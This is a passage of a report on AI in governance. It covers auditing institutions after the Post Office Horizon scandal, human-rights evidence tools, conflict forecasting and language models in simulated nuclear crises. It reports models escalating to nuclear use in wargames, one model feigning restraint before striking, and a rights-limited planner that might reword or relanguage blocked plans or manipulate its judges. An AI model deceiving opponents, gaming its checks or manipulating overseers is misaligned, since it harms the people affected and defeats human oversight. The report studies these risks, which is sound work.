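Many of the alarms would have been false. Suppose that 10,000 branches each submit one account a week, or 520,000 a year, and that the software corrupts one account in a thousand. A tool that catches 90 per cent of the corrupted accounts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the sound ones would raise about 470 true alarms and 5,200 false ones a year. Only one alarm in twelve would be real, and reviewing them all at two hours each would occupy seven people full-time. Grouping the alarms by pattern would greatly reduce this work, since a reviewer could examine one fault at 88 branches as a single case.

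The alarms would have needed to reach the Post Office's board, its outside auditors and the government department that owned it. They would also have needed to reach the courts and the defendants' lawyers, because the Post Office brought many of the prosecutions itself. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and subpostmasters could not see the data that might have provided that evidence.

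An alarm that reached only the Post Office and Fujitsu would probably have changed little, because people there had already received warnings. City AM reports that the inquiry found Fujitsu employees knew about the bugs and Post Office officials should have known. Notes of a 2010 meeting between the two organisations described the receipts and payments bug and recorded a concern that branches would lose confidence in Horizon if they heard about it. In 2013 a barrister advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer had failed to disclose bugs when giving evidence in its trials. Most of the people convicted learned of that advice only in 2020. When Computer Weekly made the Dalmellington bug public in 2015, a fix was still about six months away.

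Freeths' *Governance Lessons From The Post Office Horizon Failure* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about corporate failures, that the information often exists but does not reach decision-makers in a form that prompts them to act. An AI auditor could have made it harder for them to claim they didn't know. People would still have had to stop the prosecutions, tell the defendants and return the money, so the most useful legal measure might have been a duty to disclose every serious alarm to the defence before trial.

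AI could also shorten investigations such as those into the UK Post Office scandal. The public inquiry examined close to 2.3 million pages, according to NZ Herald's *Inquiry reveals Post Office scandal drove 13 people to suicide*. At two minutes a page, one person would need more than 45 years of full-time work to read them. The police hold eight million documents, and Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation* reports that they wanted to expand their team from 111 investigators to 210. AI could sort those documents, but it could not interview suspects or decide whom to charge. By the end of September 2026, compensation had reached about £1.73 billion for over 14,000 claimants, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

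Horizon was itself a computer system that raised alarms about people, and the Post Office trusted its output over their word. An AI auditor could do the same harm if officials treated its findings as proof. Its alarms should start an inquiry into the institution, and anyone they implicate should be able to see the evidence and respond to it.

### Testing a constitution for weak points

Auditing records can catch an institution that breaks its rules. It does nothing about rules that let a government dismantle the checks on itself.

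Hungary's old constitution had a flaw that software could have found. An amendment from 1995 required four-fifths of parliament to agree on the procedure for drafting a new constitution. But parliament could amend the constitution, including that requirement, with a two-thirds vote. In 2010 the new majority deleted the four-fifths rule and then wrote a constitution without the opposition's agreement. In general, if a rule requires a large majority but a smaller one can repeal it, the rule offers only as much protection as the smaller majority.

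Forethought calls tools that look for such flaws "charter tech". They would turn a constitution or a company's charter into a map of who can do what, and with whose consent. They would compare the map with a library of past failures, simulate what self-interested politicians might do under the rules, and suggest safer wording. In Hungary, a simulation of elections might have raised a second warning. In 2010, about 53 per cent of the vote gave the winners 68 per cent of the seats, enough to change the constitution without other parties' support.

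The legal text and election results are public, so anyone could run such a tool without special powers, though only the body that can amend the rules could repair them. Constitutional lawyers would also need to check the results, because much of what restrains politicians is unwritten. A tool that used only the text might, for example, flag the royal veto as a danger, although no British monarch has used it since 1708.

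An AI tool that looks for loopholes in constitutions is still only a design. The nearest thing in use is probably the Fraud Risk Assessment Accelerator, which the British government announced in September 2025. It looks for ways people could cheat draft policies. According to the government, in early tests the tool cut the time needed to identify fraud risks by 80 per cent. That figure doesn't measure how many real loopholes the tool misses.

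A tool that finds loopholes also helps people who want to exploit them. Forethought accepts this but argues that the tool should be widely available, so that the opposition and the press can find the same flaws. A determined government can also hire clever lawyers without it, as Hungary's did, while its critics often can't afford as many. Both replies have some force, but they work less well for constitutions than for software, where a company can often fix a flaw in weeks. Fixing a constitution can take years, and the party that benefits from the flaw may have enough votes to keep it. Such a tool is safest to use before anybody adopts the rules, when no one knows for certain who will be in power under them.

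### Help for legislators, courts and journalists

Other uses of AI are more ordinary and have more evidence to support them. In 2025 the Scottish government used Consult, a British government tool, on more than 2,000 responses to a public consultation about cosmetic procedures. The tool proposed themes, officials corrected them, and the tool then sorted the responses. Because this was the tool's first live use, officials also read every response. The British government reported that the tool's results were nearly identical to the officials', with negligible differences in how the themes ranked. A parliamentary committee could use the same method on evidence about a bill, though one consultation on a fairly uncontroversial subject is a small test.

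Courts have had problems with AI. In June 2025 the High Court in London considered a claim in which lawyers had cited 45 cases, 18 of which did not exist. The court warned lawyers that they must check AI output against reliable sources. Using AI to search a fixed set of documents for evidence is safer than asking a chatbot for precedents, because readers can check the results against the documents, but someone still has to do the checking.

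Auditors in Brazil have used a program called Alice for several years to read new public tenders and alert them to suspicious ones. In California, the non-profit newsroom CalMatters combines public records of votes, donations and hearings in a database called Digital Democracy, and uses AI to turn unusual patterns into tips for reporters. CalMatters used the database to show that Democratic legislators voted "no" less than 1 per cent of the time on average and often avoided voting instead, though reporters still had to ask the legislators why.

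| Use | Data | Legal power | Human review | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing claims with records | Internal records and public statements | Access to records, including contractors' | Oversight staff check serious mismatches | Design only for continuous checks |
| Testing charters | Legal texts, election results, past practice | None to run it, amendment to repair flaws | Constitutional lawyers | Design only, with a related tool for fraud |
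| Helping legislators | Bills, budgets, submissions | Power to demand government papers | Committee staff and members | Scottish consultation trial |
| Helping courts | Case files and verified law reports | Disclosure orders | Lawyers check every citation, judges decide | In use, with serious errors |
| Helping auditors | Tenders, contracts, payments | Audit rights | Auditors investigate alerts | In use in Brazil |
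| Helping journalists | Public records and leaks | Freedom of information and protection of sources | Reporters and editors | In use in California |

The trials measure speed or agreement with officials, and none shows that AI has made a country more democratic. *Trustworthy AI and Democracy* (Mentxaka, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) lists many possible benefits but says they depend on conditions such as transparency and human oversight. It also says that nobody has yet validated its framework empirically, and that explaining an AI's output does not show how using the AI affects democracy. To measure that effect, a researcher could give the tool to a randomly chosen half of a country's local auditors and compare how much fraud each group uncovers.

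### Who holds the records, and who gets watched

Using AI to oversee a government depends on records that the government or its contractors usually control. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed Diella, an AI system developed by a state agency, as minister for public procurement and promised tenders free of corruption. In December a court put the agency's director and her deputy under house arrest while prosecutors investigated allegations that they had rigged tenders. The allegations show why an AI used for oversight should not belong to the people it oversees, although they don't show that anyone tampered with Diella.

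Technical measures can make tampering easier to detect. If a system numbers every record in order, a missing number reveals a deletion. A hash code, which is a short string calculated from a file, changes if anybody alters the file. If an institution published its hash codes every evening, it could not rewrite old records unnoticed. The High Court's *Bates v Post Office Appendix 3* (2019) includes both sequence numbers and hash codes in its glossary of technical terms for Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system. These measures could show that nobody had altered a record since Horizon created it, but not that the original figure was correct. To check that, an auditor needs an independent source, such as a count of the cash, the bank's own records or a subpostmaster's complaint.

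An institution can also withhold inconvenient files from an AI auditor. The law could treat unexplained gaps in the records as a reason for a full investigation and protect employees who report them. Those rules would work in a democracy whose courts are still independent. Once a government controls both the courts and the records, an AI auditor would probably produce reassuring reports, and journalists with leaked documents would be more useful.

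The last objection is that an AI able to read every file in a ministry can also look for disloyal officials. In A, a government that still held its emergency powers could search the auditor's archive for anyone who had spoken to the closed newspapers. Releasing only the findings, as Forethought proposes, protects people only if nobody can change the questions in secret. The law could limit the questions to the conduct of institutions, require both government and opposition to approve new ones, and make the system keep a log that a court can inspect. Officials may still stop putting doubts in writing once they know an AI will read them, and the auditor would then lose the kind of evidence that exposed Horizon.

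## How could AI help protect human rights?

A month after the explosion, people in A's border villages begin posting that soldiers are burning houses and taking men away for helping the militia. The government denies it and has already closed the two newspapers that might have checked the reports. Outsiders would have to detect the abuses, document them, find out whether they form a pattern, warn the next village and bring a case against the people responsible. AI is already used for each step, though published error rates are scarce.

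### From a burned village to a courtroom

Satellites can photograph villages even when a government won't let investigators in. In 2016 Amnesty International began asking volunteers to mark buildings and signs of destruction on satellite images of Darfur, in western Sudan, and tens of thousands took part. Amnesty then worked with the company Element AI to train a model on their answers, so that it could search areas nobody had looked at. Burned roofs are easy to see from above, but torture and detention are not, so investigators also depend on what people write and film.

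*Cross-Lingual Stability and Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Models for Humanitarian NLP* (Nemkova, Adhikari and colleagues, 2025) measured how well six language models spot reports of human rights violations. The test texts included 1,000 Telegram posts in Russian and Ukrainian about the war in Ukraine, half of which mentioned a violation. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash missed 28 to 35 per cent of the texts that mentioned a violation and wrongly flagged 5 to 8 per cent of those that didn't. GPT-4.1 mini wrongly flagged slightly fewer but missed 45 per cent of the violations.

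Reports of violations rarely make up half of real posts. If they made up 50 in every 1,000, a model that missed 30 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 6 per cent of the other posts would flag 35 reports and 57 other posts. An investigator could read those 92 posts instead of 1,000, but would miss 15 reports. Even a correctly flagged post may describe a violation that didn't happen.

The language of the instructions made little difference to the better models, but two small ones, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, flagged more than 80 per cent of the harmless texts when the instructions were in Lingala or Burmese. Nemkova and colleagues attribute the better models' consistency to their training rather than their size, but the experiment cannot separate the two, since the two inconsistent models were also very small. Nemkova, Ubani and Albert (2025), in *Comparing LLM Text Annotation Skills*, had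 found that small models did better with instructions in the language of the posts. Small models matter because a charity can run them on its own computers, without sending witnesses' words to a company.

The Red Cross has trained an AI to read a century of files on people missing in war. Many of the files are damaged or faded. One of its technologists told WTOP, an American radio station, that the AI digitises the records much faster, but the station did not report an error rate. Even small errors would matter, because a search that needs five details to match would miss about one record in ten if the AI read each detail correctly 98 per cent of the time.

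The Syrian Archive, which preserves footage of Syria's war, has far more video than its staff could watch. A project called VFRAME built software that searches such footage for cluster munitions, weapons that scatter small bombs over a wide area. Clear pictures of the small bombs were rare, so the developers trained the software partly on computer models and photographs of 3D-printed replicas.

AI can help find patterns in records of human rights abuses, as it did for Colombia's truth commission. The commission's statisticians had more than a hundred databases of victims, in which the same person could appear several times under different spellings. They used machine learning to match the records and counted about 450,000 people killed between 1985 and 2018. They estimated from the overlaps between databases that the true number might be 800,000.

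Suppose, for example, that a church near A's border lists 300 dead and a hospital lists 200, with 60 names on both lists. The hospital has recorded a fifth of the church's names. If it has also recorded a fifth of all the dead, then 1,000 people died, although only 440 names are known. This method of estimating fails if the lists depend on each other, for instance if the hospital sends families to the church. The estimate is also sensitive to the AI's mistakes, and would rise to 1,500 if the AI failed to match 20 of the 60 shared names.

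Warnings of air strikes have to reach people within minutes. In Syria, the company Hala Systems ran a service called Sentry, which combined spotters' reports of aircraft with sound sensors, predicted where a plane was heading, and set off sirens and phone alerts. The company estimated that people got about eight minutes' notice and that casualties fell by roughly a quarter in heavily bombed areas. Nobody has tested these estimates in a controlled trial, which would have meant leaving some towns without sirens. Sentry tracked aircraft already in the air, which is easier than forecasting where mass violence will begin.

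Since 2023, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court has received evidence through an online platform with AI tools that help staff transcribe, translate and search it. Legal reasoning is harder for AI. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (Thais, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) tested models on invented cases about the right to water. In one, a settlement depends on taps that often run dry while the state spends its money on industrial projects. Gemini 3 answered 58 per cent of the questions correctly, GPT-5 54 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 51 per cent. All three could usually pick the treaty article that applied (72 to 77 per cent), but they scored only 47 to 54 per cent on one of the two questions about what kind of failure had occurred.

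These scores are provisional because experts did not rate three of the scenarios, and the two people who graded a sample of proposed remedies hardly agreed on which were good enough. For now, a lawyer could reasonably let an AI look for the relevant treaty article, but should personally decide what the state did wrong.

### Why evidence is the hard part

A court wants a record of who has held a piece of evidence since its creation and whether anyone changed it. Lawyers call this record the chain of custody, and a video that has passed through five Telegram channels doesn't have one. The eyeWitness to Atrocities app creates a chain of custody by storing the time and place of each photograph, calculating a hash code and sending everything to a secure server. In 2018 a military court in the Democratic Republic of the Congo convicted two militia commanders in a trial that used photographs from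 the app.

AI can distort evidence or destroy it. In 2024 a judge in Washington state refused to admit an AI-enhanced video in a murder trial, because the software showed what a model calculated should be there. In 2017 YouTube's software for finding extremist material removed thousands of videos that activists had uploaded to document the war in Syria. An archive therefore has to save the original file early and keep it separate from anything an AI produces.

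One fake video of a burning village could discredit real ones, and the existence of forgeries also lets a government dismiss a real video as fake. Investigators can check a video more reliably by comparing it with evidence a forger doesn't control, such as a satellite image from the same day, than by relying on software that detects fakes.

Reports of abuse also cover some places better than others. If no posts come from a village, the village may be peaceful, or soldiers may have cut off its electricity. An AI that learns from past reports will tend to search where people had phones and spoke a language it handles well.

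The people in the records face the greatest danger. In January 2022 the Red Cross disclosed that hackers had accessed the data of more than 515,000 people, including missing people and their families. Making such files searchable helps relatives, but it would also help a thief. A's army could use a tool that detects reports of abuse to find out who is filming. Collecting data can hurt people even without a leak. The Red Cross told WTOP that it will not fly drones where the sound frightens people who have recently come under attack.

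Findings may also go to an organisation that would rather keep them private. The founder of Transcend, a company that uses AI to analyse conflicts, told WTOP that mining companies want to keep child workers and forced labour out of their supply chains and, if such abuses do get in, to "make sure it's quiet and taken care of". That might stop the abuse, but it would not give the victims a legal case. Warnings about the Post Office's Horizon system similarly stayed inside the organisations they embarrassed.

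### How models answer questions about rights

An AI that plans for a government would also have to judge which actions violate people's rights. *UDHRBench* (Raad, Morssy and colleagues, 2026) tested four chatbots with 1,124 questions about the 30 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. It judged 42 per cent of Grok's answers contrary to the Declaration, along with 36 per cent of Gemini's, 11 per cent of ChatGPT's and 10 per cent of those from Fanar, a Qatari model. Fanar's figure makes it look better than it was, because it gave no usable answer to one question in eight. In the answers judged contrary to the Declaration, the chatbots rarely rejected a right openly and instead argued from efficiency or security.

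The same two researchers wrote the questions and judged the answers, and some of their verdicts are debatable. For example, they counted it as a failure when Grok and Gemini accepted the detention of someone who had made credible public death threats, which are a crime in many countries. The percentages therefore partly measure agreement with a strict reading of the Declaration.

Comparing a model's answers across languages avoids that difficulty. For *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), Samway, Takagi and colleagues wrote 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right, translated them into eight languages and scored eleven models' answers from 1 (strongly reject) to 5 (strongly endorse). Most models accepted restrictions more readily in Chinese and Hindi than in English. GPT-3.5, an old model, scored 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. Machine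 translation may explain some of the difference, but A's cabinet could not rely on a model's advice about a curfew if that advice depended on the language of the question.

The models also gave up economic and social rights more easily than civil and political ones, and they accepted severe restrictions more often in a declared emergency, especially after a natural disaster. International law allows some of this, so it is not necessarily a mistake. The effect of instructions is more worrying for a country like A. When Samway and colleagues told the models to defend either individual rights or government authority, the average score in English moved by 3.1 points out of a possible 4. Claude Sonnet 4 moved least, scoring only 2.4 even when told to defend authority, but whoever wrote the hidden instructions could largely determine the answers of most other models.

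AI models' answers about human rights can depend on whose rights are at stake. In *Hedging and Non-Affirmation*, Javed, Yanni and colleagues (2025) asked seven models whether people of 205 national and stateless identities should have rights such as a fair trial. They counted an answer as hedging if it gave any weight to an opposing view. In four models, hedging depended significantly on the group. Gemini 2.5 Pro hedged at least once for 29 per cent of the identities. The evidence is weaker for Claude Sonnet 4, which hedged for only around five identities, too few for the statistical test to be reliable. No model hedged about slavery or torture, and the models hedged most about voting in elections. Adding "given their history" to a question increased hedging in every model, which is a problem for disputes where both sides bring up history.

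Training on a wider range of cultures may not solve the problem. In *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) asked five older models questions from a worldwide survey of values. Models whose answers were further from Western opinion were 2 to 4 per cent more likely to give answers that conflicted with human rights, especially on gender. The comparison included Asian, Arab and African rights charters, so the conflict was not only with a Western standard.

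### Rights as limits on a plan

*Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (Bajgar and Horenovsky, 2023) proposes using negative rights to restrict what an AI may do. Negative rights protect people from interference such as killing, torture or theft, while positive rights entitle them to something such as schooling. Every AI could be required to leave people unharmed, but it makes little sense to require every AI to provide schooling. Governments also agree more about negative rights than about positive ones.

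Before acting, the AI would estimate the chance that a court or similar body would find that its plan violates human rights. It would reject any plan whose risk exceeded a very low threshold and count any lower risk against the plan. The threshold cannot be zero, because almost every action carries some risk. Bajgar and Horenovsky set the penalty for a violation by dividing the most the AI could gain from its task, which must have a limit, by the risk at which it should refuse. If a task is worth at most 100 points and the AI should refuse at a risk of 1 in 1,000, the penalty is 100,000 points. A plan with that risk then loses 100 points on average, which cancels the largest possible gain.

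The alternative is to have the AI keep total rights violations as low as possible. The philosopher Robert Nozick called this a "utilitarianism of rights" in 1974 and argued for limits instead. Suppose A's security service expects the militia to bomb a market, and an AI compares three plans. Each detention without charge counts as 1 and each killing as 50.

| Plan | Detained without charge | Expected killings | Total |
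|---|---|---|---|
| Detain the men of two villages | 200 | 2 | 300 |
| Guard the market and warn traders | 0 | 8 | 400 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 20 | 1,000 |

An AI that minimises the weighted total of rights violations would detain the 200 villagers. An AI with limits on its own actions would rule out that plan and, if its goal is to save lives, guard the market. Eight people would then be expected to die instead of two. This is the main objection to limits, and Nozick left open whether they should hold in a catastrophe. But the total depends on how many detentions count as equal to one killing, and nobody has agreed on that number. If it were 30, guarding the market would have the lower total, at 240 (8 × 30) against 260 (200 + 2 × 30). The expected deaths are also conditional forecasts, which AI makes badly and which an official who wants the arrests could adjust, while the detention plan would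 certainly deprive 200 people of their liberty.

Limits alone do not produce a plan. In this example, doing nothing would break none of them, even though human rights law requires governments to take reasonable steps to protect life. A promise never to prosecute the soldiers who burned the villages might also stay within them. Bajgar and Horenovsky restrict their proposal to civilian AI and suggest adapting the laws of war for military uses, so the proposal would not cover much of what A's cabinet wants.

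The AI must also recognise violations, which current models do too inconsistently. A planner that could resubmit a blocked plan might find a wording or a language in which it passes. It might also look for the nearest plan that is technically allowed, such as confining the villagers to their homes "for their safety". Bajgar and Horenovsky consider both this gaming and the possibility that an AI would manipulate the judges to be open problems. They suggest withholding some plans at random and having a later, better-equipped court assess what the AI predicted those plans would do. The court would have to be independent of the government using the AI, because a court that A's government controlled could approve the detentions, and the AI would then treat them as lawful.

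## How well do AI systems foresee conflict and behave in simulated crises?

An AI that helps one country's cabinet plan has to estimate what another country will do, ideally before violence breaks out at the border. People were trying to give early warning of political violence long before language models existed. Their record is good for wars that are already under way and poor for new ones.

### Early warning before language models

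In 1994 the American government set up what became the Political Instability Task Force, a group of researchers looking for signs that a country was heading for civil war or the loss of its democracy. Jack Goldstone and colleagues published the group's best-known model in 2010. It used only four facts about a country: its type of government, its infant mortality, whether several of its neighbours were at war, and whether the state discriminated against a minority. On data from 1955 to 2003, the model was more than 80 per cent accurate at separating countries that would face a crisis two years later from those that stayed stable. Type of government mattered most, and partial democracies split into hostile factions were at greatest risk.

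Researchers at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo run a system called ViEWS, which publishes forecasts every month. It estimates how many people will die in fighting in each country up to three years ahead. For Africa and the Middle East, it also makes estimates for squares about 55 kilometres across.

Forecasts like these work best where people are already fighting, because most wars continue from one month to the next. If 30 countries are at war this year and 27 of them are still at war next year, anyone who predicts "no change" for those countries will be right about 90 per cent of them. The economists Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh call outbreaks in countries that have been at peace the "hard problem" of conflict forecasting. Poverty and factional politics show which countries are at risk, but they change slowly, so they are little help in predicting when a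 war will start. In January 2022 the fighting in eastern Ukraine was killing few people, and the best sign of a much larger war was a build-up of Russian troops, which data on past deaths did not include.

New wars are also rare, so models that try to predict them raise many false alarms. Suppose that 160 countries are at peace and three of them slide into war each year. A model catches 80 per cent of the new wars and wrongly warns about 20 per cent of the countries that stay peaceful. Over ten years, it would catch 24 of the 30 new wars and raise 314 false alarms, so only one warning in 14 would be right. Even if a model caught 90 per cent of the wars and wrongly flagged only 5 per cent of the peaceful countries, about three in four of its warnings would be wrong. A model that always predicted peace would be right 98 per cent of the time but useless, because it would miss every war.

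Whether one in 14 is good enough depends on the action taken in response to a warning. The first model would flag about 34 countries a year. A foreign ministry could send an envoy to each of them, but the United Nations could not send peacekeepers to them all.

### How to score a forecast

Language models might do better on new wars because they can read about troop movements and speeches as well as tables. Researchers usually test this with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an AI gives an attack a 20 per cent chance, it scores 0.2² = 0.04 if no attack happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if one does. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

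The formula gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe, because doing so gives them the lowest, and therefore best, expected score. Someone who believes the chance is 20 per cent can expect a score of 0.16 by forecasting 20 per cent, 0.20 by forecasting 0 per cent and 0.25 by forecasting 50 per cent.

When events are rare, though, even a poor forecaster can score well. Someone who gave each of the 160 peaceful countries a 2 per cent chance of war would have an average score of about 0.018 without knowing anything about them. Two forecasters' scores are therefore comparable only if they answered the same questions or if the scores are adjusted for the difficulty of the questions.

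### Are the machines level with the best people?

The best-known comparison is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. According to Epoch AI, its questions come from prediction markets and from databases, including ACLED, which records political violence. ForecastBench converts difficulty-adjusted Brier scores to a scale where 100 is perfect and 50 is an uninformed guess.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found no reliable difference in accuracy between the leading AI systems and superforecasters, people with some of the most accurate records in forecasting tournaments. This does not establish that the two groups are equally accurate. If Cassi AI's system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, a gap like the one observed would appear by chance about 41 per cent of the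 time. For two entries from xAI, the figures were 16 and 15 per cent.

Good Judgment disputes the claim. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but some of its objections are sound. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human scores come from a single round in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving and answer new questions. The company's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that many questions concern weather, sports and financial data, where access to data helps an AI more than judgement does. One superforecaster remarked that if enough systems enter, one will eventually beat the human score by luck. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which should answer the first objection.

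AI systems compare less well with humans on market questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reported that superforecasters scored 80.3 on these questions and the nearest AI 75.8. ForecastBench gives entrants the current market price, which human traders set, so an AI can score well by repeating it. *The copier line*, an analysis of the standings on 11 August 2026, found no entrant that beat the price it had received, after correcting for the analysis's 527 comparisons. The superforecasters' market score is also based on only 57 resolved questions, which together count for as much as their 521 database questions, so each market question has about nine times the weight. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that equalled superforecasters on ForecastBench but trailed the market consensus on a harder set of questions.

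Metaculus, a forecasting website, has run more direct contests. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes how Metaculus combines the best AI systems into a team and compares it with about ten expert forecasters on around 100 questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* lists four of these contests, from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025. The experts won all four, by 11.3, 8.9, 17.7 and 20.0 points, and only the 8.9-point win could easily have been luck. Their lead showed no sign of shrinking during that year.

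The gap between AI systems and top professional forecasters seems to have shrunk. In mid-2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* put the best AI systems at about 31 on a skill scale where top professionals scored 36, and predicted they would catch up in about six months. That estimate came from extending a trend line and adding an allowance for better software around the models, not from a contest. An AI's victory in the Metaculus Cup that September is fairly consistent with it.

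None of these results is for wars alone. *AIA Forecaster* criticises ForecastBench for including questions on chess players' ratings and a Metaculus series for including questions on podcast rankings. An AI could therefore match superforecasters overall and still be worse at judging what B will do with its launchers. Forethought gives a reason to expect this. Language models are inconsistently calibrated and often fail to recognise when a question is unlike those they learned from, and past frequencies help least with many of the most important questions. Whether war will break out in a peaceful country is one such question. A useful test would score AI systems only on peaceful countries and compare them with a forecaster who gives every country a 2 per cent chance of war. Since only a few new wars start each year, the test would take several years to produce a clear result.

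### Language models in charge of countries

A planner also has to choose what to do, and most of the evidence about how AI systems choose comes from games. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues put language models in charge of eight invented countries. For 14 turns, each country chose from 27 kinds of action, ranging from peace talks to a full nuclear attack. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably. Some entered arms races, and in rare cases a country used nuclear weapons. Even when the game began without a crisis, only GPT-4 did much to reduce tensions. Those models are now obsolete, but other researchers have reused the design. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) adapted it to measure legal and moral harm, since a country can avoid escalation and still bomb civilians.

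The experiment that attracted the most attention is *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as leaders of two nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They chose simultaneously from 30 options, from complete surrender to nuclear attacks on cities.

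At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, meaning a smaller one aimed at military targets, in 95 per cent of the games. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) describes this as models reaching for the nuclear trigger "95% of the time", but the figure is a share of games, not of decisions. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser option, and a random accident built into the game escalated it to all-out war.

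After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

The rules explain much of this. The side that escalated further on a turn gained territory, and enough territory won the game. A threat to destroy cities counted only as an ordinary nuclear threat until one side had used a nuclear weapon, which gave both sides a reason to use one. The briefings also encouraged escalation. One warned the player of "total annihilation" for the side that hesitated, and another stated that "all options must be considered".

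The rules also left almost no deals that both sides would prefer to fighting. One side's gain was always the other's loss, and destruction mattered mainly because it weakened a side's forces for later turns. The absence of concessions is therefore weak evidence about whether a model would advise A's cabinet to give up part of a valley to avoid a nuclear war.

The effect of deadlines is harder to dismiss. GPT-5.2 lost all four games against other models when there was no deadline and won six of eight when there was one. With a deadline, its typical peak escalation rose from moving tactical nuclear weapons forward to threatening cities. Payne attributes this to time pressure but acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different stories, including a plot to overthrow the player's government. Whichever was responsible, a model that seemed restrained in one setting was ready to use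 nuclear weapons in another. A's cabinet has until morning, so testing its adviser without a deadline would not be enough.

The models' predictions of one another failed much as early warning does, by missing sudden changes. Claude's forecasts were close to the opponent's actual move 66 per cent of the time, mostly because opponents tended to continue as before. In one game, GPT-5.2 spent 18 turns building a reputation for restraint. On the nineteenth turn, Gemini predicted a conventional mobilisation, but GPT-5.2 ordered several nuclear strikes.

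### The same question, five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with multiple-choice questions instead of games. Researchers from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI wrote 151 scenarios and put different countries in the leading role. They asked the models to recommend an action and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the options were to do nothing hostile, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear force.

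Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model. The rates of nuclear use are lower than in Payne's games, but small chances add up over a long crisis. His games averaged about 31 decisions, counting both sides. If each decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, 47 per cent of games would include at least one strike (1 − 0.98³¹). The rules and briefings of his games would have to account for the rest of the nuclear use he found.

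The answers were also unstable. Each model answered every question five times, with the options shuffled each time. In the escalation scenarios, all five answers agreed only 43 per cent of the time. In 24 per cent of cases, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something non-nuclear in others. A cabinet that asked only once could be advised to make a nuclear threat without learning that the same model might recommend a non-nuclear option if asked again. Asking many times and reporting the spread of answers would reveal the problem. However, consistency does not guarantee restraint. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

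Several things that should perhaps matter less changed the advice:

- The country. Models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31 per cent of answers on behalf of North Korea and 10 per cent on behalf of the United States. Some of this may reflect real policy. When the team examined a sample of answers closely, a quarter of those for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.
- The wording. Two added sentences, one saying that the state's survival was at risk and one raising the possibility of a large nuclear strike, increased nuclear choices by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM. They made no significant difference to the other five models.
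- The language. Jensen and colleagues cite a study in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

An older CSIS test, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), found that models often gave China and Russia less escalatory advice than they gave the United States and Britain. In the newer test, the United States received the fewest nuclear recommendations of any country. The two studies used different models and questions, so their results don't necessarily conflict. But such findings can go out of date quickly, and an official who corrected for the bias in the older study could easily make a newer model's advice worse.

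The list of options also matters. Only one of the five was peaceful, and a model that answered at random would have picked a nuclear option 40 per cent of the time. When the team added "None of the above" to a small sample of questions and asked for a recommendation, models chose it in 19 per cent of escalation answers. On arms control, they chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed conditional cooperation. A mediator between A and B would want proposals like these, but the original test did not allow them.

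### How people play the same games

Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had human players face the same choices, so their results cannot show whether models are more warlike than people. In an earlier experiment, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave 214 national security experts and several language models the same imaginary crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers changed with the scenario. They were also poor at playing particular people, and answered much the same way whether the instructions described them as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths.

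Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, compared six more recent models with groups of students in four training exercises, about the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and an American wildfire. The models picked the same action as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time in the first round, and 16 to 33 per cent in the second. Each decision offered three to six options, so random picks would have matched the students' choices about as often as the models did in the second round.

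The models' choices also became more severe between rounds, as did the students', but the increase was larger for Gemini and Claude. The explanations sounded gentler, since all the models wrote mostly about stability, coordination and reducing risk. A minister who read only the explanations might not notice how much harsher the recommended actions had become.

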